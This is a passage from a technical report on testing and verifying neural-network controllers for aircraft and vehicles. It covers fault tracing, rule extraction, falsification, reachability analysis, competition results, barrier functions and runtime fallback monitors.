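The researchers also tried a model checker on the code for the whole simulation, but it ran out of memory on the first pass, while the networks were learning. When they removed the networks and repeated the 487 tests, the undefined numbers disappeared. Together with the roll gain, this suggested that the fault was in the network that corrects roll.

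They recorded that network's inputs and outputs and found a moment when every input was an ordinary number but an output was undefined. The roll network's code alone was small enough for the model checker, which traced the failure from those inputs to an exponential function. The program had not checked the size of the value it passed in. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, e^x is too large to store when x exceeds about 709. The computer then records infinity, and a later step such as infinity minus infinity is undefined. Limiting the value before the exponential removed the failures.

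### What rules about test outcomes can show

TAR3's rule helped the researchers decide which networks to examine, but it could not identify the cause. Removing the networks gave stronger evidence because it changed one part of the system and kept the tests the same. *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality* (2026) draws this distinction between statistical models, which predict failures from past experience, and analysis of what caused a particular failure.

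The rule also differs from those extracted from a controller. Its condition bounds a design setting and its conclusion is that a test will probably fail, so it does not describe the network's output for any measurement. Its range therefore cannot be meaningfully compared with the specified range of the network's inputs.

Rules learned from test outcomes can even include conditions that have no effect. Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul (2026), in *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging*, learn such rules for simulated vehicles. In one example, a car's engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute for the first 10 seconds. The learned rule for passing has three conditions:

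- The throttle is at most 54.5% for about the first 7 seconds.
- The brake input is at least 212.3 from about 17 to 33 seconds.
- The throttle is at most 59.3% from about 36 to 42 seconds.

The brake condition and the later throttle condition apply after the 10 seconds end, so they cannot affect the result. Ghazal and colleagues measured how reliable their rules were by simulating new inputs drawn from within the rules' bounds. On average, 69% to 89% of these inputs passed, depending on the method. A rule for passing is therefore a reason to test a range further, but it isn't reliable enough to justify calling the range safe.

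### Choosing tests within a region

*Combinatorial testing* covers every combination of a few factors at a time, but not every combination of all of them. *TestifAI* (2026) notes that this method assumes most failures involve only a few factors. NASA's 487 runs covered every combination of bins for any three gains, but any four gains have 5^4 = 625 combinations, so at least 138 were untested for each group of four. The runs could therefore have missed a fault that occurs only when four gains have particular settings.

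*Boundary-value testing* targets the points where behaviour or responsibility changes. For the one-input controller, these are the end of the specified range at x = 2, the reversal at x = 3 and the largest value the sensor interface can deliver. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends tests near the limits of verified safety envelopes and at transitions between normal and degraded operation. The edge of each extracted rule is also a boundary, because the controller's law can change there.

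If engineers don't know where in a region failures might lie, they can spread the tests evenly. *Adaptive random testing* places each new test far from earlier ones that passed. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2026) explains that this method assumes failing inputs lie next to each other. It is therefore better at finding a wide region of reversed commands than isolated faults.

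In *falsification*, a program searches for a starting state or a sequence of inputs that makes the closed loop violate a requirement. It runs a simulation, reads a score and adjusts the inputs to lower that score. The usual score, as *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026) describes, is *robustness*, the margin by which a run meets the requirement. If a car must not exceed a speed of 120 in the first 20 seconds and peaks at 119.6, its robustness is 0.4. A peak of 120.2 gives −0.2, which is a violation.

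Falsification needs a requirement, but the requirement can concern the aircraft instead of the controller's output. Even if no document states the right command at x = 4, the aircraft must still avoid the ground. Engineers can therefore simulate the closed loop to judge a region for which they have no intended output.

*Adaptive stress testing* searches for the most likely failure. As *Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes it, a learning program chooses the disturbances and receives a reward that favours probable paths to failure. A well-known application searched for the most likely paths to a mid-air collision in a prototype collision avoidance system.

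For the one-input controller, suppose the gusts follow a normal distribution with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and the aircraft starts with no drop. A single gust of 3 degrees after two calm steps takes the drop to 3, where the correction vanishes. Successive gusts of 1, 2 and 1 degrees take it to 1, 2.5 and 3. The relative likelihood of these two sequences depends on the sum of the squared gusts, which is 9 for the single gust and 6 for the series:

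e^{(9 − 6)/(2 × 0.5²)} = e^6 ≈ 400.

The series is about 400 times as likely, so an engineer who tested only single large gusts would greatly underestimate the danger. This estimate depends on the assumed distribution, which may be least certain for the rare weather that matters most.

### How much an unsuccessful search proves

Researchers compare falsification programs in an annual competition, with ten runs for each requirement and up to 1,500 simulations per run. FReaK, one of the most successful entrants in 2025, fits an approximate linear model to simulator data, finds the path in that model with the smallest margin and tries that path in the full simulator.

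Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues instead used a language model, GPT-5 mini, to propose each input, with a limit of 100 simulations. Their method ranked first on 14 of 21 requirements in their comparison with the 2025 entrants. The table gives the average number of simulations needed to find a violation. Unless noted, the search succeeded in all ten runs.

| Requirement | Random search | FReaK | Language model |
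|---|---|---|---|
| A car does not exceed 120 in 20 seconds | none found | 4.8 | 1.0 |
| A neural controller settles a levitating magnet | 38.6 | 2.0 | 97.0 (one run in ten) |
| The same, with a wider tolerance | none found | 30.9 | none found |
| A neural controller holds the pressure in a steam condenser | none found | 45.1 | none found |

The language model was given the names of the car's inputs, such as throttle and brake, and immediately proposed full throttle without braking. Input names help less when the weakness is in a neural controller's weights. On the magnet, random search did better than the language model. Larger models did better in the researchers' tests, so current models might need fewer attempts.

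The steam condenser results show that a search can miss a violation that exists. Khandait (2025) reports in *ARCH-COMP 2025* that FReaK found a violation of the condenser's requirement in all ten runs, while the other programs that tried found none. FReaK did not enter in 2026, and Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* that no program found the violation that year. An engineer who had only the 2026 results might have concluded that the controller was safe.

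Some programs also estimate the share of the input space that fails. One of these, Part-X, gave upper limits on that share at 95% confidence in the 2026 competition. For a requirement on a line of five cars, it found violations in nine of ten runs, yet its printed limit was zero. For an F-16 that must avoid the ground, it found no violation and again gave a limit of zero, although other programs found crashes in all ten of their runs. The failing share may be too small to appear in the printed figures but can still include a crash. Engineers who report an unsuccessful search should therefore state the method, the number of simulations and the ranges it covered.

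### When the simulator is outside its own range

Engineers build simulators from measurements taken mostly in normal flight conditions. So outside the specified range, the simulator may be as poorly tested as the controller.

Gupta, Guenther and colleagues used a simple model with one damping value, one natural frequency and one delay to describe the pitch response of NASA's F-15 under its adaptive controller. The model closely matched their full simulation of the undamaged aircraft. After simulated damage, with the controller's network fully trained, the match was worse, and the fitted delay rose from 0.005 to 0.026 seconds. The full simulation is also a model, so it could also have been wrong about the damaged aircraft.

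One response is to vary the uncertain parts of the simulator. Let k be the fraction of each command by which the drop falls, so that k = 0.5 in the undamaged one-input loop. A 1-degree gust at x = 2 takes the drop to

2 − 2k + 1 = 3 − 2k.

This exceeds 2 whenever k is below 0.5, so the earlier conclusion that the loop never leaves the specified range has no margin. If engineers know k only to within 10%, they must treat the region as reachable.

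A second simulator can expose mistakes in the first. The falsification competition similarly reruns submitted inputs with an independent checker. The checker could not confirm some violations reported by FalCAuN, a program that checks only sampled moments and can get what happens between them wrong. But two simulators may share the same incorrect aerodynamic data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than new measurements from a wind tunnel or a flight.

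### What hardware and flight tests add

*Advanced Verification and Validation Procedures and Tools*, a talk by Jacklin (2006), sets out a sequence of increasingly realistic simulations for learning controllers. Engineers begin with a desktop model and then run the controller on the flight computer. *Hardware-in-the-loop* simulation uses a cockpit and the flight computer, while software still simulates the aircraft. Later stages connect a real aircraft on the ground or put a pilot in a moving simulator.

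The flight computer can introduce delays and rounding that a desktop model leaves out. Gupta and colleagues note that delays can lead to *pilot-induced oscillations*, in which a pilot's corrections arrive too late and make the motion worse. However, if the software that simulates the aircraft is wrong in the unspecified region, using a real cockpit does not correct the error. Jacklin warns that more realistic testing costs more, and that a project short of money or time may limit what the software does instead of improving it.

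Flight tests measure the response of the real aircraft and pilot. Gupta and colleagues found in simulation that after a canard failure the network reduced some of the unwanted pitching without altering the response to the pilot's controls. NASA flew this type of controller from 2006 to 2008. *Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) reports that the results with control surface faults ranged from a slight improvement in pitch rate to occasional pilot-induced oscillations in roll. The simulation results concerned pitch at one speed and altitude, so they provided no evidence about roll.

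Flying straight into a suspected region would be dangerous, so test teams normally approach a limit in small steps, compare each flight with the prediction and stop if the two diverge. A software switch can also return control to a conventional system. These precautions let teams test the edge of a region, but the most dangerous inputs may be tested only in simulation.

### Choosing a remedy

Sometimes engineers should write the missing requirement and leave the controller unchanged. The one-input controller makes no correction when the nose is above its target (negative x). If another system handles that case, engineers can specify an output of zero for negative x and verify that the controller produces it. Writing the requirement takes someone who knows what the aircraft should do, and the requirement needs its own tests and documents. For x above 2, however, any sensible requirement would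 include a nose-up correction, so the current controller would fail it.

Retraining can remove the fault from the network itself. In the formula u = ReLU(x) − c ReLU(x − 2), adding a training example with an output of 2 at x = 4 would move c towards 1, and at c = 1 the correction stays at 2 for every larger drop. In a large network, such retraining can change outputs throughout the input space, so engineers then have to repeat the rule extraction, tests and proofs.

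Narrowing the operating envelope leaves the network unchanged but makes the aircraft less useful. It works for conditions the operator controls, such as altitude or load. However, a sudden gust or broken sensor may still produce inputs in the region.

*Clamping* an input replaces any value beyond a limit with that limit. If engineers clamp x at 2, the one-input controller treats every larger drop as 2 and outputs 2. A *runtime monitor* can instead switch to a simple fallback controller, such as u = x, whenever x exceeds 2. The table shows the drop, starting at x = 2, over three gusts of 1.5 degrees and two calm steps.

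| Arrangement | Start | Gust | Gust | Gust | Calm | Calm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5.5 | 8 | 13 |
| Output limited to 0 or more | 2 | 2.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Input clamped at 2 | 2 | 2.5 | 3 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Monitor with fallback u = x | 2 | 2.5 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 1.44 | 0.72 |

Clamping the input prevents the loss of control, but the correction no longer grows with the drop. If the 1.5-degree gusts continued, the drop would keep increasing by half a degree per step. Clamping is also riskier with several inputs. If engineers clamp altitude but not speed, the controller acts as though the aircraft were at a different altitude, and training may never have included that combination of altitude and speed.

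The fallback does best in this example, but engineers have to verify it as a second controller. They must also test the switch, because a jump between two commands can disturb the aircraft, and noise near the limit can cause rapid switching. A sensor error can also keep the monitor from acting when it should. If the sensor reads 2 degrees too low, a true drop of 3.5 degrees appears as 1.5, and the monitor does not act.

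Extracted rules can supply a monitor's limits. Jacklin lists rule extraction among the tools for assurance in flight and describes it as "a type of safety wrapper", shown to be useful for networks trained before flight. Failed tests can also supply limits, since they identify conditions in which the controller should hand over control. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) covers this general kind of protection on the VISTA F-16, a research jet. It uses control barrier functions, which restrict commands to keep the aircraft within a chosen set of safe states.

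Engineers can combine these remedies. For the one-input controller, they could sensibly require a nose-up correction above x = 2, retrain the network to provide it, and keep a monitor for readings outside the range covered by the new tests. If retraining is too expensive, the monitor and fallback could meet the same requirement, provided the sensor is reliable enough.

### Confidence in a network that keeps learning

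NASA's *Confidence Tool* estimated whether a network had learned correctly during flight, which a monitor with fixed limits cannot do. It calculated a probability distribution for the network's weights from the data and converted this into an interval around the network's output. A wide interval meant that the data left the output uncertain.

Gupta and colleagues tested the tool in simulation at Mach 0.75 and 20,000 feet. The interval was narrow in normal flight, widened sharply when a canard failed, and narrowed again as the pilot moved the controls and the network adapted. Jacklin describes a similar test with a failed tail surface and notes that the tool does not need the correct weights to work.

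Such a tool could reveal the unspecified region of the one-input controller, because training data between 0 and 2 do not determine c. If the tool assigns c a standard deviation of 1, the standard deviation of the output is 0 at x = 2 and 2 at x = 4, so the interval correctly widens outside the training range. But this works only if the tool considers many values of c, and the width depends on the assumptions made about c before any data arrived.

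A narrow interval does not mean that the output is safe, because a network that learns from a sensor with a constant error can produce a narrow interval around a wrong output. The interval is widest just after damage, when the aircraft most needs the network's help. Engineers must determine in advance how wide an interval should trigger the fallback, and whether the fallback can fly the damaged aircraft.

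Further learning can invalidate an earlier check even if nothing breaks. Jacklin says sensor noise in steady flight can cause this. Suppose a network estimates how much the pitch rate changes per unit of command, the true value is 0.5, and the noise is up to 0.01. A command change of 1 gives an estimate between 0.49 and 0.51. A change of 0.01 gives an estimate between −0.5 and 1.5, so the network could wrongly learn that the control works backwards. Jacklin suggests switching off learning when the aircraft does not need it, or regularly making deliberate control movements large enough to measure.

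Once learning resumes, engineers can extract the rules again, as Darrah and colleagues proposed, or limit how far the weights may move and test the controller across that whole range. They also need to plan for a restart in flight, a concern Jacklin raises. A network that restarts with its original weights would lose what it had learned about the damage, so the tests should include those weights on a damaged aircraft.

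## What can formal analysis prove about a region?

A test covers one input or one flight, so even a long search without failures leaves the inputs between the tests unchecked. A formal proof can cover every input in a set. Engineers who have found an unspecified region can use formal analysis to check whether the extracted rules describe the network correctly there and whether the aircraft can ever reach the region.

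### Is a rule true of the network?

A rule holds for a network if every input that meets the antecedent produces an output that meets the conclusion. A verifier checks the rule by searching for a counterexample. In a ReLU network, it can check each on/off pattern of the units by solving a linear program.

One earlier rule for the one-input controller was that if x is between 1.5 and 2.6, then u is between 0.8 and 2. Two patterns cover this range of x. Up to x = 2, u equals x and rises from 1.5 to 2. Above x = 2, u equals 6 − 2x and falls from 2 to 0.8. The rule is true because u stays between 0.8 and 2 in both patterns. It would be false if the range extended to x = 2.7, where u is 0.6.

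Wurm (2025) proved in *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* that this check is *co-NP-complete* for ReLU networks. A problem is in co-NP if every "no" answer has evidence that a computer can verify quickly. Here the evidence is the on/off pattern of a counterexample and which side of each rule boundary it lies on. A co-NP-complete problem is also at least as hard as every other problem in co-NP. As with #P-hard problems, computer scientists do not expect a fast algorithm that solves every instance of such a problem.

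The proof turns a known hard problem, 3SAT, into a rule check. A 3SAT formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. Let f be a function that leaves numbers between 0 and 1 unchanged, raises lower ones to 0 and cuts higher ones to 1. A few ReLUs can compute it. For a formula with q clauses, the construction is:

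1. Give the network one input x_i, between 0 and 1, for each variable.
2. Compute f(2x_i − 1), which stands for "true", and f(1 − 2x_i), which stands for "false". At least one of the two is always zero.
3. For each clause, add the three values it mentions and apply f. The result is zero if all three are zero.
4. Add the q clause values, subtract q − 1 and apply ReLU.

The output is 1 only if every clause value is 1. Each clause then contains at least one positive value, and making those choices satisfies the formula. If the formula cannot be satisfied, every input makes at least one clause value zero, so the output is always zero. The rule "if every input is between 0 and 1, then the output is below 1" is therefore true exactly when the formula has no solution. A fast program for checking rules could also solve 3SAT quickly, and no fast program for 3SAT is known.

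The antecedent in this construction is a plain box, so even simple rules are hard to check. But the construction needs one network input for every variable, and the hard cases have many inputs. With few inputs, most on/off patterns are impossible, so a program can check a rule piece by piece. Worst-case hardness is therefore no obstacle in principle for a controller with three or four inputs, although the computation can still be long. For a controller with 39 inputs, like the InnoCube satellite's, there is no guarantee that a check will finish, though a particular check may finish quickly.

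### Do the rules contradict each other or leave a gap?

Wurm calls a set of rules *consistent* if at least one network can satisfy all of them. Suppose one rule sets u to 2 for x up to 2, and another sets u to 0 for x above 2. No input falls under both rules, but no ReLU network can satisfy them both because ReLU networks are continuous. If the rules' antecedents are a positive distance apart and each conclusion allows some output, a network that satisfies all the rules always exists.

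A contradiction in the extracted rules proves that the extraction went wrong, and engineers can find it without running the controller. But consistent rules can still be false of the controller. For example, the rule "u is 0 for every x" is consistent because some network obeys it, but the one-input controller does not.

Wurm's second property, *exhaustiveness*, requires the rules to allow at most one output for each input. This is stricter than requiring the rules to cover every input. The rule "if x is between 0 and 2, then u is between 0 and 2" covers the whole specified range but allows many outputs for every x. For rules built from linear conditions, checking consistency (with ReLU networks as the candidates) and checking exhaustiveness are both *co-NP-hard*, meaning at least as hard as every problem in co-NP.

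Engineers should not require such rules to be exhaustive. Wurm proved that a ReLU network can obey a finite, consistent and exhaustive set of them only if it computes a constant. This is because each rule's conclusion limits the output without referring to the input. Wherever the output varies, shifting the inputs slightly within a small box gives a different function that has the same range of outputs there and breaks no rule. The result does not apply to the exact rules for a ReLU network, because a conclusion such as u = 6 − 2x makes the output depend on the input.

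Checking for gaps, meaning inputs that no rule covers, is more useful. The edges of ten box rules cut the range of each input into at most 21 pieces. Four inputs give at most 21^4 = 194,481 cells, and a computer can quickly check whether some rule covers each one. Seventeen inputs give up to about 3 × 10^22 cells. A constraint solver can skip most of them, but this problem is also hard in the worst case.

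Beyene and Sahu (2022), in *Practical Analysis of Neural Networks Using Constraints Solving*, proposed passing extracted rules to such a solver. Their program translates the rules into logical implications with unknown parts, and the solver searches for a way to fill them in that proves a safety property. They tested it on a simulated self-driving car in four scenarios, with 1,382 to 12,414 rules. The solver returned a result each time, in 123 to 2,575 seconds.

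The solver checks the rules, not the network. The two differ greatly here because the network reads a camera image, while the rules refer to the positions, speeds and directions of the vehicles. The network could give different commands for two images that show the same positions in different lighting, and the rules cannot represent that. Beyene and Sahu give no bound on how far the rules and the network can differ, so their results apply only to the rules.

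### When a proof about a surrogate carries over

Let g(x) be the network's command and r(x) the rules' command. Suppose engineers have proved that r(x) ≥ L for every x in some set X, where L is the smallest safe command. They can draw a conclusion about the aircraft in three situations.

If the rules replace the network, the command is u = r(x), so r(x) ≥ L implies u ≥ L. VIPER's decision trees were meant to be used this way.

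If they install the network and the rules match it exactly, then g(x) = r(x) ≥ L for every x in X. Chang and colleagues' trees match their networks exactly.

If the rules are only approximate, engineers need a proved error bound ε that holds throughout X:

|g(x) − r(x)| ≤ ε, and therefore g(x) ≥ r(x) − ε.

To conclude that g(x) ≥ L, they must prove the stronger statement r(x) ≥ L + ε.

In the closed loop, the error acts like an extra disturbance. Each command in the one-input loop reduces the drop by half the command's value, so an error of up to ε shifts the next state by up to 0.5ε. Suppose the rule is u = x for x between 0 and 2, with a proved error of at most 0.1. With gusts w between 0 and 1, the next drop could be as high as 2/2 + 0.05 + 1 = 2.05 or as low as −0.05. The proof that the drop stays between 0 and 2 then works only for gusts between 0.05 and 0.95.

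A fidelity score cannot replace the error bound ε, because it averages over samples. The bound must also cover the whole region being analyzed. The rule u = x has no error between 0 and 2, but a valid ε for the range from 0 to 4 is 6, which is too large to prove anything useful.

Some verification programs build their own surrogate with a proved bound. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes one, CROWN-Reach. It encloses the network between linear lower and upper limits, as PREMAP does, and combines those limits with a model of the plant. An engineer could do the same with extracted rules by proving limits on the difference between the network and each rule.

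### Can the closed loop enter the region?

The one-input loop follows

x' = x − 0.5u + w,

where x' is the next drop and w the gust. Between 0 and 2 this is x' = 0.5x + w, which is why gusts between 0 and 1 never take the loop out of the specified range.

A single gust of 2.2 is enough to break this. From x = 2 it takes the drop to 2 − 1 + 2.2 = 3.2. Above 2 the controller gives u = 6 − 2x, and in still air the loop becomes

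x' = 2x − 3, or x' − 3 = 2(x − 3).

The distance from 3 doubles at every step, so the drop grows from 3.2 to 3.4, 3.8, 4.6 and 6.2 without another gust. The same formula explains why drops between 2 and 3 recover.

Real controllers have many inputs and plants with curved dynamics, so engineers cannot usually solve the equation by hand. *Reachability analysis* follows whole sets of states instead:

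1. Start with a set that contains every permitted starting state.
2. Compute limits on the controller's commands over that set.
3. Compute a set that contains every state the plant could reach by the next step under those commands and the assumed disturbances.
4. Repeat until the time limit, and check whether any of the sets touches a forbidden set.

An engineer can use the unspecified region as the forbidden set. If the computed sets never touch it, the loop cannot enter it within the time limit. If they do touch it, the loop may still never enter it, because the sets can include states that the loop never reaches. Most reachability programs are *sound*, meaning they never approve a false claim, but not *complete*, meaning they cannot decide every case.

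The one-input loop shows where the extra states come from. A simple program might record only that x and u are each between 0 and 2. It must then allow x = 2 with u = 0, a pair the controller never produces, so it computes a maximum of 3 for x' with gusts of at most 1. Splitting the range into halves lowers the computed maximum to 2.5, and splitting it into quarters lowers it to 2.25. A program that also records u = x computes the correct maximum of 2. Better programs therefore track how commands depend on states, and split sets where that is not enough.

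### Reachability results for neural networks

Analyzing a real controller can require splitting the problem into many parts. Clavière and colleagues studied collision-avoidance networks in a scenario where an intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies straight, with both aircraft at fixed speeds and the same altitude. They divided the intruder's possible starting positions into 629 arcs and its headings into 316 ranges, which gave 198,764 starting sets. The controller can choose among five turn rates each second, so one set could lead to 5^20, or about 10^14, sequences of commands in the 20 seconds they allowed. To limit this number, their method merges nearby sets that have the same command. Merging is sound but makes the sets larger, which raises the chance of a false alarm.

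An annual competition called ARCH compares programs on smaller closed-loop problems. In 2025, as Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, describe, five programs attempted 12 problems. The largest number of inputs was 12, and no network had more than five hidden layers or a thousand neurons. Four programs attempted the same problems in 2026. These are some of that year's results:

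| Requirement | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A car keeps its distance for 5 seconds | proved, 3.2 s | proved, 2.9 s | proved, 0.5 s |
| A quadrotor settles at a set height within 5 seconds | proved, 33 s | proved, 3,466 s | undecided |
| An aeroplane stays within its limits for 2 seconds | violated, 6.8 s | violated, 6.1 s | violated, 1.9 s |
| A spacecraft obeys a speed limit while docking | undecided | none listed | undecided |
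| A robot avoids an obstacle (ordinary training) | proved, 412 s | proved, 135 s | none listed |
| The same, with training on sets of inputs | proved, 2.3 s | proved, 22 s | proved, 7.6 s |

The networks in the last two rows have the same size and perform the same task. The one in the last row was trained on whole sets of inputs instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times as fast. Engineers who expect to need a proof can therefore make verification easier by choosing a suitable training method.

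A "proved" result covers only the listed starting states. In the car problem, the car's initial speed varies by just 0.2. CORA verified a cart-pole controller only after shrinking each of the four starting ranges to 40% of its width, which leaves about 2.6% of the original volume. The times in the table therefore cover small parts of an operating envelope, and covering a whole one could take many thousands of such runs.

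The competition also includes a collision-avoidance problem in which the networks advise a pilot to climb or descend. An intruding aircraft starts about 130 feet below the pilot's, and the two must stay more than 100 feet apart vertically for ten seconds. The programs ran under two fixed assumptions about how sharply the pilot responds.

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
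|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | safe | safe |
| 22.5 | safe | unsafe |
| 25.5 | unsafe | unsafe |
| 28.5 | unsafe | unsafe |

CORA and CROWN-Reach gave the same verdict in all eight cases, and each took less than half a second per case. At 22.5 feet per second, both columns use the same networks and starting states, so the verdict depends entirely on how the pilot responds. "Worst" means the response that brings the aircraft closer to the intruder at each step. The actual requirement covers every possible sequence of responses, including many that these two strategies don't test.

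### Proofs for decision-tree controllers

Decision trees suit reachability analysis because their conditions cut a box of states exactly into smaller boxes, each with a single action. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) uses this to verify trees directly. The program moves each small box forward using the plant's dynamics, drops any box that lies inside another with the same action, and repeats.

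The first test covered six tree controllers for the cart-pole task, three fitted with VIPER and three trained with SYMPOL. All six had nearly perfect average returns, and the program proved all six safe for the first 10 steps, the horizon that VIPER's designers had used. It could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one tree the proof covered only 27 steps.

An unproved tree may still be safe, because the boxes slightly overestimate the reachable states. For two of the VIPER trees, however, the researchers found actual runs that failed before step 200. For one of them, only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states led to failure, so a test of 1,000 random runs would have had about a 1 in 8,000 chance of finding a failure. This is strong evidence against relying on average performance or on a proof over a short horizon.

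VESPA then uses the failed proofs for retraining. It traces each unsafe box back to the earlier states that led to it, starts half of the new training runs from those states, and verifies the retrained tree. König and colleagues compared this with the same loop using only ordinary starting states:

| Task and measure | Before | Ordinary starts | Starts from failed proofs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average number of steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 85.2 | at least 92.7 |
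| Mountain car: runs that ended with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 46 of 60 | 53 of 60 |

The mountain car proofs cover every starting position in the task and show that the car reaches the hilltop within 200 steps. For cart-pole, no run produced a proof for all 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. Retraining allowed longer proofs but lowered the average cart-pole return from 496 to 423.

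These trees are meant to be the controllers themselves, so the proofs need no error bound. Both tasks have few inputs, though, and König and colleagues note that the proofs take more work as the number of state variables and the size of the tree increase.

### Proofs without a time limit

The argument that the one-input loop stays between 0 and 2 holds for any number of steps because it relies on an *invariant*, a set of states that the loop cannot leave once inside. If an invariant contains every permitted starting state and no forbidden state, the loop is safe forever, and engineers only have to check that no single step leaves the set.

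A *barrier function* describes such a set with a formula. For the one-input loop, let B(x) = x(x − 2), which is at most zero exactly when x is between 0 and 2. The proof shows that B is at most zero at every permitted start, that B is positive at every forbidden state, and that if B is at most zero now, it is at most zero at the next step. Finding B for a complicated plant is difficult. Researchers sometimes train a second neural network to serve as B, but as Marzari and colleagues point out, engineers then have to verify that network too.

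Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, avoid this by reusing safety proofs that control engineers already have. Such a proof often concerns a *control envelope*, the set of commands allowed in each state. If the envelope is safe forever and the network always chooses an allowed command, the network is safe forever too.

An envelope can also supply a requirement that the specification lacks. Suppose engineers decide that the one-input loop may use drops from 0 to 3, with gusts between 0 and 1. The drop stays in that range if x − 0.5u is between 0 and 2, so the allowed commands are

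2x − 4 ≤ u ≤ 2x.

The controller satisfies this requirement for inputs between 0 and 2. Above 2, its correction is 6 − 2x, which meets the required minimum of 2x − 4 only when x is at most 2.5. The envelope therefore marks the inputs from 2.5 to 3 as a *counterexample region* and records how the controller fails there. At x = 2.8, for example, the correction should be at least 1.6, but the controller gives 0.4.

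For real aircraft, the limits of an envelope are usually curved, while most network verifiers accept only linear conditions. Teuber and colleagues wrote an algorithm called Mosaic to bridge this difference. It has four main steps:

1. Enclose each curved condition between straight pieces.
2. Divide the inputs into parts, so that an ordinary verifier examines each part only once.
3. When the verifier finds a possible violation, find the surrounding region in which the network is linear.
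4. Check the original curved condition exactly in that region, and discard the violation if it came only from the straight pieces.

The last step makes Mosaic complete as well as sound. Dividing into parts matters just as much, because simply expanding the collision-avoidance conditions could have produced 39 trillion separate problems, while Mosaic needed about 19,000.

Teuber and colleagues applied it to a set of networks for vertical collision avoidance, each with 270 ReLUs. The previous advisory determines which network runs. The analysis covered intruders in level flight, with height differences up to 8,000 feet and 6 to 40 seconds before the aircraft meet.

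| Previous advisory | Result | Counterexample regions | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do not climb | safe | none | 0.35 |
| Do not descend | safe | none | 0.28 |
| Descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more | unsafe | 49,428 | 5.45 |
| Climb at 1,500 or more | unsafe | 34,658 | 5.18 |
| Strengthen descent to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 5,360 | 4.05 |
| Strengthen climb to 1,500 or more | unsafe | 11,323 | 4.89 |
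| Strengthen descent to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 5,259 | 3.66 |
| Strengthen climb to 2,500 or more | unsafe | 7,846 | 4.45 |

In one of the unsafe cases, the network advised the pilot to climb and then to descend strongly. Six seconds later, the two aircraft were within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. For the "do not climb" advisory, checking only the straight pieces would have raised false alarms, and the exact check was needed to establish safety.

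The two safe results have no time limit, but they hold only under certain conditions. The analysis ignored the advisory "clear of conflict", as earlier work had done. When the researchers looked at intruders that climb or descend, a partial search found counterexamples for these two networks as well. The analysis also requires an envelope already proved for the plant, and proving one for a new aircraft takes considerable work.

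Engineers can use the complete list of counterexample regions to retrain the network or to decide when to switch to a fallback controller. But the list for one network has nearly 50,000 regions, so engineers would need a program to use it, and they would have to group the regions before they could understand the fault.

### How likely is the loop to enter the region?

Worst-case proofs don't help when the worst disturbance is very rare. *Probabilistic model checking* instead calculates the chance of reaching a forbidden state. Engineers divide the states into a finite number of cells, work out the probability of moving from each cell to every other cell, and use a program to combine these probabilities over many steps.

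Suppose the air in the one-input loop is calm except for gusts of 1.5 degrees, each step having a 1% chance of one. Three cells are enough for a rough answer:

| Current drop | After a calm step | After a gust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 | at most 2.5 |
| 2 to 2.5 | 1 to 2 | 2.5 to 3.5 |
| above 2.5 | counted as lost | counted as lost |

If every gust from the first cell leads to the second, the loop is lost after two gusts in a row. The chance of this within 1,000 steps is about 9%. This is an upper limit because a drop near zero would survive two gusts. Smaller cells would give a lower figure.

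The calculation assumes that gusts are independent. If each gust had a 50% chance of being followed by another, as in a storm, the limit would rise to about 99%. A probabilistic proof therefore needs good evidence of how often disturbances occur and how likely one is to follow another.

Marzari and colleagues distinguish *step-wise* methods, which examine one decision at a time, from *multi-step* methods, which include the plant. Multi-step methods are less developed for neural controllers. Only three appear in their comparison, and two of those give probabilistic guarantees. Adding requirements about sequences of events can make the model exponentially larger, so many programs estimate the probabilities from simulated runs and give a statistical confidence level instead of a proof. The survey also describes a lack of standard multi-step benchmarks, although the ARCH competition has used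 the same 12 closed-loop problems since 2024.

### What every proof assumes

A proof about the closed loop applies to a model of the plant. In the one-input loop, the invariant fails if commands have even slightly less effect than in the model. The model also includes timing. In a pendulum problem from the ARCH competition, most programs modeled a controller that updates its command every 0.05 seconds, and they proved that the requirement holds. One program, immrax, modeled continuous updates and found a violation with the same network.

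The proof can be just as sensitive to the limits on disturbances. The invariant from 0 to 2 holds for gusts of up to 1. If repeated gusts reach 1.01, the first takes the drop from 2 to 2.01, and the excess over 2 roughly doubles at each step until the seventh gust takes the drop past 3 and the controller pushes the nose down. Engineers should therefore report how far a disturbance limit can rise before the proof fails, because a proof with no margin may offer little protection. Sensor errors need their own limit, since the calculation treats the measured drop as the true one.

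Most proofs, including Wurm's, treat the network's calculations as exact, but a flight computer rounds every result. Engineers can include rounding in the error bound ε. If gusts never exceed 0.99, the invariant's upper limit still holds with a total error of up to 0.01 per step. Overflow is more serious because the result is not even approximately right. The undefined numbers in NASA's adaptive controller came from an exponential too large to store, a fault that would not exist in exact arithmetic.

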